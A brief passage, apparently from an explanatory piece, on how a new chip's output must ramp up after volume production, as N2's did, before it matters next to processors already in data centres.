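After volume production starts, output of a new device would still have to ramp up, as N2's did. Its makers would then need to produce enough chips to be significant compared with the processors that data centres already run.
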